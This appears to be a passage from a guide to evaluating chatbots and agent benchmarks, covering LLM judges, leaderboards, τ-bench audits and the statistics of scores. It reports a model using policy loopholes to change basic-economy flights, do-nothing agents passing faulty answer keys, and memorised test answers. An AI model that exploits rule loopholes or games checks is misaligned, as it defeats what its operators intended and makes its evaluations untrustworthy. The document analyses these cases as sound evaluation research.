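They also tested the wording of the questions. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 70% of readers gave the most common answer. When they asked readers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one, 87% gave the most common answer. Each question got only about 20 answers, all about the same pair of conversations, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Testing the wording is still sensible, but it takes more than 20 answers per question.

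The method needs two rounds of human work, although *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) notes that evaluators can reuse each stored conversation in many comparisons. To avoid the first round, Li and colleagues also had each system talk to itself. This gave nearly the same ranking, with one exception. A system from the company Hugging Face lost to the best chatbot in 57% of comparisons when both had talked to people, but in 82% when both had talked to themselves. The loss rate rose because the system's conversations with itself quickly broke down, a fault that users would not have seen.

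Side-by-side comparison can be more or less sensitive than a rating scale, depending on which chats are judged. For chats about Wikipedia topics, comparison detected significant differences between 8 of 10 pairs of systems, and the scale detected 6. For casual chats, the scale detected differences in 5 of 9 pairs. Comparison detected only 3 when judges read the systems' chats with people, but all 9 when they read self-chats, in which each system talks to itself.

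### Which method costs less

Smith and colleagues tested several evaluation methods on the chatbot BlenderBot and three weaker variants of it. Paid workers either chose between two replies at every turn, compared two whole conversations, or talked to a single system and rated each turn and the whole conversation. The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won when the systems were judged on preference.

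| Full model against | Two replies, each turn | Two whole conversations | One system, each turn | One system, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A model not trained on dialogue datasets | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method came first in every row. The researchers suggest that a difference in length is obvious when two conversations are side by side, while a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone in the middle of a chat.

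The per-turn figures look more impressive than they are because they count which model won most turns in a conversation. Counting every turn separately lowers the 93% to 82%. The researchers also treated a high win rate for the full model as a sign of a good method, because they expected that model to be better. A method that merely rewarded long replies would do well in the first row.

Pairwise ratings took about six hours of paid work per question for each pair of systems. Single-system ratings took 4.4 hours per system for all three questions in the study. At those rates, comparing four systems on three questions takes about 18 hours with single ratings and more than 100 with all six pairs, though the two methods would not give equally precise results. An evaluator with many systems could start with single ratings, then run pairwise comparisons only on the systems with the closest scores.

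### From votes to a ranking

To rank several systems, the evaluator has to combine the results for different pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The evaluator finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. In an invented example, readers compare each pair of three chatbots 90 times.

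| Pair | Votes | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 30 | 67% | 63% |
| B against C | 60 to 30 | 67% | 63% |
| A against C | 63 to 27 | 70% | 74% |

The votes on A against B and B against C suggest that A is twice as strong as B and B twice as strong as C. That would make A four times as strong as C, so A should win 4/(4+1), or 80%, of their comparisons, but it wins only 70%. The best fit is a compromise, with strengths of 2.84 for A, 1.68 for B and 1 for C. Leaderboards usually convert each strength $s_i$ to $400\log_{10}s_i$ plus a constant, which puts A 181 points and B 90 points above C.

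A model that gives each system a single strength score can't represent every pattern of wins. In Li and colleagues' data, a chatbot designed to ask many questions beat a simple baseline 57% of the time, but human speakers beat that chatbot more often than they beat the baseline (71% against 60%). The model would predict the opposite. The result may be due to chance, or the chatbot may have had a fault that was noticeable only when it was compared with a person.

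Some evaluators instead use Elo, a method from chess that updates ratings after each result, so the order of the results matters. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used Elo to rank seven language models, each with 1,488 comparisons. Llama-3.1-405B won 708 and Mistral-Large won 659, yet Mistral-Large had the higher rating, 989 against 961. If every pair met equally often, as the equal totals suggest, Bradley–Terry would put Llama ahead. Evaluators who already have all the votes have little reason to use Elo.

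### Public vote leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, visitors type any message they like, get replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. This collects far more votes than a laboratory could pay for, but nobody sets the criterion, so one visitor may reward accuracy and another charm. The ranking also depends on who visits and what they ask. Many voters can't check the facts in a reply, so they may be satisfied with a wrong answer, like the programmers in the Copilot study.

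Judges can also favor longer replies. When the paid workers in the BlenderBot study explained why they had chosen the wordier model, they often used words like "detailed". Adding the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model as a predictor gives an estimate of how the systems would compare at equal length, but this adjustment doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 variants are equally good, the highest of their scores will be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would add about 20 points.

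### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads a conversation along with instructions and returns a score or a choice. The instructions usually contain a rubric, which defines each quality and describes what a high or low score means. For the chat about films, "Does the reply contradict anything the user said? Answer yes or no" is a better question than "Rate the conversation from 1 to 5", for the same reasons as with human readers.

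Single scores take little work, since each conversation needs only one, and the evaluator can add new systems later. Pairwise choices can separate systems whose scores are nearly equal, but comparing ten systems with one another means judging 45 pairs. *TD-Eval* uses both methods for task-oriented systems. GPT-4o first scores every reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fits the conversation, agrees with the database and follows the service's rules. It then compares whole conversations from two systems and chooses one or marks a tie.

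Scoring each turn can catch errors that the agent later corrects. In one example, an agent suggests a restaurant although the database search found none, and later corrects itself. The conversation gets full marks on MultiWOZ's Inform and Success metrics, but the judge lowers the score for that turn.

On 90 dialogues that people had also rated, the judge's kappa with them was 0.52, compared with 0.34 for the benchmarks' own success measures. The 0.52 is less impressive than it looks because Acikgoz and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes all five scores are equally likely by chance, while nearly 90% of human ratings in an earlier round were 4 or 5. If 45% of human ratings are 4 and 45% are 5, a judge that picks 4 or 5 at random gets a kappa of 0.31. The pairwise results also need caution because the paper gives two versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first in both, but Mistral-Large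 is second in the text and fourth in the table.

### How often judges agree with people

The table gives kappa from two studies. The first three rows come from *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The last row comes from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models respond when a user disagrees with them.

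| What the judge scored | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Fit with the user's personality and background | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| How human the reply sounds | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| What happens to the model's claim, in four categories | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The figures from Gong and colleagues are probably too high. They cover only 59 replies, and the raters could see the judge's scores while choosing their own.

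Subasic and colleagues found much weaker agreement, with correlations of only 0.23 to 0.40 between single LLM judges' scores and human ratings of content. Asking a yes-or-no judge to explain its answer lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.23. This is a harsh test because the raters scored how closely each reply matched the script writer's, while the paper describes its judges as reference-free, so they would not have seen the scripted reply. A simple measure of similarity between the two replies reached a correlation of 0.58.

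### Order, length and the judge's own style

In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). It made the same choice only 65% of the time, and otherwise mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the choices conflict. The researchers also padded answers by repeating points in different words. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. Those models are old, so an evaluator should repeat both tests with the current judge.

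Judges may also favour text from their own model family. To guard against this, Gong and colleagues' benchmark EYT-Bench separates three roles. One model plays a user with a personality, a mood and a goal, the model under test replies, and a third model scores each reply and decides whether the user reached the goal. The rules require a different model family for each role, but in the main experiment Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the user and the judge, and also one of the 17 models tested.

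As a check, Gong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescore 46 of the conversations. If the first judge had favoured Gemini models, their scores should have dropped, but the empathy scores of the two Gemini models in the sample rose by 10 and 31 points out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 61. There is no sign of favouritism towards Gemini, though the evidence is thin, with about four conversations per model. They conclude that changing the judge does not change the ranking. That is hard to accept, because all 17 models' average empathy scores lay between 56 and 77, and shifts this uneven would reorder them.

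Each model tested in the benchmark also had to guess the user's underlying motive, which the simulated user had recorded. On one set of personalities, accuracy ranged from 8% to 80%, a far wider spread than in the judge's scores. Giving the simulated user a definite motive for the model to discover lets evaluators check part of an open conversation against a known answer.

### Checking a judge before relying on it

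A judge that works for one set of conversations may fail on another, so evaluators need human labels from their own data. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, an expert labelled 320 replies chosen to cover different models, tasks and kinds of disagreement. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The agreement between the two experts shows how much agreement evaluators can reasonably expect from the judge.

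A smaller check can mislead, and its agreement rate is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one author compared 80 of the judge's quality verdicts with their own and agreed with 74, or 92.5%. *ES-MemEval* (2026) shows how much the correction can matter. When a model had the full conversation history, the judge and people gave the same score 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. When the model searched the history instead, they agreed 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19. People had given nearly all of those replies high marks, so there was little variation for the judge to match.

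Overall agreement can also hide a bias towards one system. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator wants to know how often two chatbots contradict the user, and has people and a model judge check 100 replies from each.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions that people found | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, found by the judge | 8 | 3 |
| False alarms by the judge | 6 | 1 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
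| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Contradiction rate according to the judge | 14% | 4% |

Chatbots A and B are equally good, and the model judge agrees with people equally often on both, yet its verdicts make A look more than three times as bad as B. The evaluator can only see this by counting the judge's missed contradictions and false alarms separately for each chatbot. Reading the seven contradictions the judge missed may also show why it missed them, for example because B contradicts users politely.

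Real judges have such biases. The judge in EYT-Bench scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 16 points higher than people did on a 100-point scale, the largest gap for any model. Its empathy scores were 4 points too high in the first turns and 10 points too high later, which would favor a system whose conversations run longer. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-5.4-nano as the judge with the larger GPT-5.4-mini lowered some models' results much more than others'.

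Running the same judge again does not reveal this kind of error. Acikgoz and colleagues ran their judge five times on the same replies and got almost identical scores, but a biased judge could also produce such consistent scores.

### What judges can and cannot score

Model judges do best on narrow questions that they can answer from the conversation. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) reports high agreement between people and a model judge on whether a reply respects a constraint from earlier in the conversation, and scores changed little with a different judge. Model judges also seem able to assess tone, since agreement in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) was strongest for empathy and respectful tone.

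Fine distinctions are harder to judge. The judge in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* was tested on replies that both experts had labelled the same way. It matched the experts' labels 84% to 96% of the time for most kinds of label, but only 44.9% for the four-way label in the table above. When the judge was asked only whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85.2%. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to the categories, but the two experts agreed on these replies, so part of the problem must lie with the judge.

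Judges are also weak when a good answer depends on the user. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), which covers conversations about health misinformation, the judge was best at rating whether advice was practical and worst at rating whether it fitted the person's situation. Human raters also agreed least about how well advice fitted the person. *ATOD* (2026) found that people differ over when it helps for a system to take the initiative. A judge may score these qualities confidently even though there is no settled human opinion for it to match.

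A judge also cannot verify what is missing from its input. A reply can name the wrong director of a film in a friendly, fluent sentence, and a judge without a reference may accept it. Questions about such facts have known answers, so the evaluator should check replies directly against those answers. Actions also need direct checks, as Im's experiment with forbidden database changes showed.

The human labels can also show which kinds of reply still need human raters. In the data from Subasic and colleagues, a yes-or-no judge matched the raters' most common answer 93% of the time when all five agreed, 80% when three or four did, and about 76% when only two did. An evaluator could use the judge for the kinds of reply on which people usually agree, and pay several people to rate the rest.

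## Auditing a benchmark and planning enough runs

Evaluators need to check benchmarks as carefully as they check judges. Nekvinda and Dušek's audit of MultiWOZ showed that switching scoring scripts could change how systems rank, and auditors have since found faults in the live tests that replaced recorded conversations. Even a benchmark without faults gives only a rough score if it has few tasks.

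### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that ends every conversation immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

In 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The answer key for these tasks doesn't require any particular words in the reply, so a system passes if it leaves the database unchanged.

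Requiring repeated success doesn't help, because the do-nothing agent scores 38% on pass^k for any $k$, while a real agent's score falls as $k$ grows. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints all the data for the customer. It scored 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks require only a short piece of text, such as "4", that appears in the output.

The reported 38% overestimate of performance on τ-bench is the score an agent can get without any skill. A real agent's score is not necessarily 38 points too high, because the agent may have refused for the right reason.

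Suppose two agents each pass 35 of the 50 airline tasks. One passes all 19 refusal tasks and 16 of the 31 tasks that need a change (52%). The other passes 10 refusal tasks and 25 of the tasks that need a change (81%). Both score 70%, but they have different faults, so an evaluator should report the two kinds of task separately.

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist and applied it to ten agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could misjudge the result, and all ten omitted information that readers need to interpret the scores. For end-state checks, auditors can use the checklist to assess whether the key includes every acceptable final state, whether it covers records that should stay the same, and whether a trivial change could match the key by luck.

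### Corrected tasks and new scores

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every shop and airline task in τ-bench by hand. They estimate that wrong answer keys limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. For example, an agent that followed the rules would fail one shop task because the key includes exchanging an item for the identical item, although the rules require a different option. It would also fail one airline task because the key includes giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the rules allow only after a change or cancellation.

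They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions had too little detail. In one, the customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and only one matched the answer key.

Anthropic made its own corrections to the airline tasks and reported the results in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Who corrected the airline tasks | Original | Corrected |
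|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first among the three models Cuadron and colleagues tested. A ceiling of 70% could have lowered its score by at most 30 points, but the score rose by 33.6, so clearer instructions or chance must explain part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%, the estimated ceiling, on the original tasks and were 10 points apart after the corrections. The two teams used different corrections and simulated users, so the top and bottom halves of the table are not comparable.

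Sierra reported correcting 27 airline tasks and 26 shop tasks for *τ³-Bench*, drawing on Amazon's audit and Anthropic's proposed fixes. For the models it reran, airline scores rose by 14 to 20 points, while changes in shop scores ranged from a slight fall to a 5.5-point rise. A new model's 15-point lead over an old published airline score may therefore come entirely from the corrections.

Evaluators can also drop faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton's HAL leaderboard, on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks and offers the other 26 as a separate test. This is simple, but a score on 26 tasks is less precise than one on all 50.

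Reading failed conversations reveals answer keys that are too strict, but finding keys that are too lenient requires reading some of the passes too. The do-nothing agent is also worth rerunning after any correction, since a correction can change its score. Cuadron and colleagues changed some keys from no action to a booking or cancellation, and at least one in the other direction.

An auditor reviewing failed conversations can start with the tool calls that change the database, which make up only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change lowered the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. This difference is partly due to the benchmark's scoring, which is based on the final database.

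Developers can catch many faults before release. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with emotional customers, a manual review of 580 tasks found 101 that needed correcting. A person also completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial, which showed that those tasks were possible.

### A solution the key did not foresee

One of the τ²-bench airline's rules is that customers can't change flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. In some tasks, a customer with such a ticket needs to travel on another day, and the key expects the agent to refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule:

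- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the right day.
- It upgraded the ticket to a higher class, which the rules allow even for basic economy, and then changed the flights, which they allow for the higher class. In some cases it could downgrade the ticket again afterwards.

Each step followed the written policy, but the final database didn't match the key, so the agent failed.

Anthropic called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" in its launch post, as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). But in the system card, it called both routes loopholes and said that the upgrade route led to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

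There is a good case that the key was too narrow for at least some tasks. Yao and colleagues themselves described cancelling and rebooking as the right response to some requests of this kind, when the ticket was still within the cancellation period. The corrected keys from Cuadron and colleagues also include an upgrade to economy before a flight change. But an airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets might well object to a customer upgrading, changing the flight and downgrading again.

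The score doesn't show whether the route is acceptable, so the evaluator has to ask whoever is responsible for the policy. If it is acceptable, the answer key should include its final state. If it isn't, the policy should say so. When Anthropic added wording that ruled out any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Under that wording, a model that still changed the flight would clearly be breaking a rule.

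Anthropic corrected several kinds of fault at once, so the published figures don't show how much the loopholes alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

### Leaked tasks and scores near the ceiling

The tasks, databases and past conversations of τ-bench are public, so a developer can train on them, even by accident. Test tasks can also leak through the agent's prompt, if its worked examples include them.

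Filtering test material out of the training data helps, but some gets through. Anthropic drops documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test, yet reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed in its training data. In one answer, a model trained on this data calculated the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer, which it had probably memorised.

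A comparable sign in a booking test would be an agent using the correct reservation number before the customer or a lookup has supplied it. For a broader check, the evaluator can write new tasks of similar difficulty, keep them private, and see whether the agent does much worse on them than on the public ones.

A benchmark can also become too easy. According to the system card, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.2% on τ²-bench's phone tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.0%. With 114 tasks run five times each, that difference is about one conversation in 570. The same tasks clearly separated both models from Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 71.5%. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a Stanford collection of test results, now marks the benchmark as saturated.

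In Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, a task counts as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Developers of dialogue benchmarks could use the same rule to find tasks to replace. They should keep the replaced tasks as a separate check, because an update to the agent can still break something that used to work.

### How precise a score is

Even with perfect tasks, a different set of equally good tasks would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all the tasks the evaluator might have written. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, each run once, the 95% confidence interval is

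$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% success, this is ±8.4 points for 115 tasks and ±12.7 points for 50. HAL's 26 airline tasks give ±17.6 points.

The formula fails when the measured success rate is close to 100%. An agent that passes all 114 phone tasks gets an interval of ±0, but an agent with a true success rate of 97.4% would also pass them all about 5% of the time.

Evaluators often run each task several times to get more data, but repeated attempts at one task are not equivalent to attempts at different tasks. If a task involves a rule the agent always misreads, every attempt fails, and the evaluator learns nothing new about other requests from the repeats.

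Suppose an agent's chance of success is $x_i$ on task $i$, and the evaluator runs each task $K$ times. Miller splits the variance of the score into differences between tasks and luck within each task. For pass-or-fail tasks, the evaluator can estimate both from pass^2, because the average of $x_i^2$ is the chance of succeeding twice in a row:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\underbrace{(\text{pass}^2-p^2)}_{\text{between tasks}}+\underbrace{\frac{p-\text{pass}^2}{K}}_{\text{within tasks}}\right]$$

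Here pass$^2$ is the measure pass^2, not a square. More trials reduce only the second part. With 70% success and a pass^2 of 60%, the two parts are 0.11 and 0.10/$K$, which gives these 95% intervals:

| Tasks | 1 trial each | 4 trials each | 8 trials each | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 | ±10.2 | ±9.7 | ±9.2 |
| 115 | ±8.4 | ±6.7 | ±6.4 | ±6.1 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±5.1 | ±4.9 | ±4.6 |

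An evaluator who counted 115 tasks with four trials each as 460 independent tasks would report an interval of ±4.2 points instead of ±6.7. Running 200 tasks once each gives a much narrower interval than running 50 tasks four times each, though both take 200 conversations. Measuring reliability with pass^k still requires repeated trials.

Similar tasks cause the same problem. An evaluator might write 50 tasks and make four versions of each by changing the names and dates. If an agent passes or fails all four versions together, the 200 tasks provide only as much information as 50. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

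Lowering the model's sampling temperature is not a good remedy either. Miller points out that it can change the average score and can turn random variation between trials of the same task into fixed differences between tasks, which more trials can't reduce.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for every agent. If two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes much of this shared variation. In an invented example, agents A and B each attempt the same 115 tasks once:

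| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 62 | 20 |
| A fails | 8 | 25 |

A succeeds on 71.3% of the tasks and B on 60.9%, a difference of 10.4 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the interval for the difference is ±12.2 points, so A's lead could easily be chance. Only the 28 tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails help show which is better, and A wins 20 of them. The paired interval, which uses the difference on each task, is ±8.9 points, so A is probably better.

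Developers seldom publish results for each task, so readers usually cannot do this. In Anthropic's tests on the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.2%, a difference of about three tasks. Readers cannot tell from the averages alone whether that difference is real.

### A complete plan for a booking assistant

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace version A of its restaurant booking assistant with version B. The plan below uses the set-ups from earlier sections.

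| Part | Amount | What it would reveal | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200, unpublished: 140 need a change to the bookings, 30 a refusal and 30 only an answer | which kinds of request go wrong | success for each kind |
| Check of the keys | two people attempt every task by hand, without seeing the key | wrong keys, missing solutions, vague instructions | how many tasks changed, and why |
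| Do-nothing and print-everything agents | one run each | tasks that take no skill | both scores, beside those of A and B |
| Simulated users | 3 models, 4 trials per task, both versions: 4,800 conversations | success, reliability, and how far both depend on the simulator | success, pass^4 and the paired difference, for each simulator |
| Check of the simulators | 150 conversations, 25 for each pairing of version and simulator | user errors that changed the result | how often they helped or hindered each version |
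| Human users | 100 of the tasks, one person per task and version: 200 conversations | whether people get similar results and favour the same version | success, paired difference and ratings |
| Check of the LLM judge | 100 conversations per version, labelled by two people, plus 50 per version with planted faults | faults the judge misses and false alarms | both rates for each version |

If the company's tasks are as error-prone as those in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, about 35 of the 200 will need repair. For the 60 tasks that call for a refusal or an answer, the key should require a specific fact in the reply, such as the reason a booking is impossible. The do-nothing agent should then score zero, rather than the 30% it would score if an unchanged database were enough to pass those tasks.

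The simulated users cost about $670, excluding the assistant's own costs. This assumes 14 cents per conversation, which Gul and colleagues estimated for chats without tools. The human conversations take about 33 hours of paid time at ten minutes each.

Is this enough to detect a useful improvement? Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time:

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

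Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within tasks for each version, and $\omega^2$ is the variance between tasks in the difference between the versions. Suppose both versions have the variances used above, 0.11 between tasks and 0.10 within them, and that task difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 between the versions. Then $\omega^2$ is 0.11, and with 200 tasks and four trials $\delta$ is 7.9 points for each simulator. To detect 5 points, the company would need about 500 tasks.

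The human part is less precise. With 100 tasks and one conversation for each version, the interval for the difference is about ±11 points. That is enough to detect a badly wrong simulator, but not to confirm a small improvement.

Some simulated users will make mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed 150 τ²-bench conversations with GPT-4.1 as both agent and user. They found at least one user error in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail conversations, and errors that could decide the outcome in 13% and 12%, respectively. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, labels serious errors by whether they helped or hindered the agent. The company needs both counts, because errors that mostly help B would make B look better than it is.

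The audit includes planted faults because real ones may be rare. If 10% of conversations contain a false statement about a booking, the 100 labelled conversations for each version will include only about ten such conversations, too few to compare how often the judge misses these errors between versions. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the company should report results for the two separately.

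The report should also give the versions of the tasks, assistant and simulators, the settings, the turn limit, and how the evaluator handled crashed and rerun conversations. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends replacing a single pass-or-fail result with separate results for tool calls, task completion and the verified outcome. The company could then distinguish an assistant that called the wrong tool from one that made the right booking but failed a faulty check.

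Suppose A succeeds 70% of the time and B 75% with one simulator. The interval for the difference is ±5.5 points, so B could be anywhere from half a point worse to 10.5 points better. The company can be fairly confident that B is not much worse with this simulator, but not that it is better. Doubling the trials to eight per task would narrow the interval only to ±5.1 points, while writing another 300 tasks would narrow it to ±3.5.
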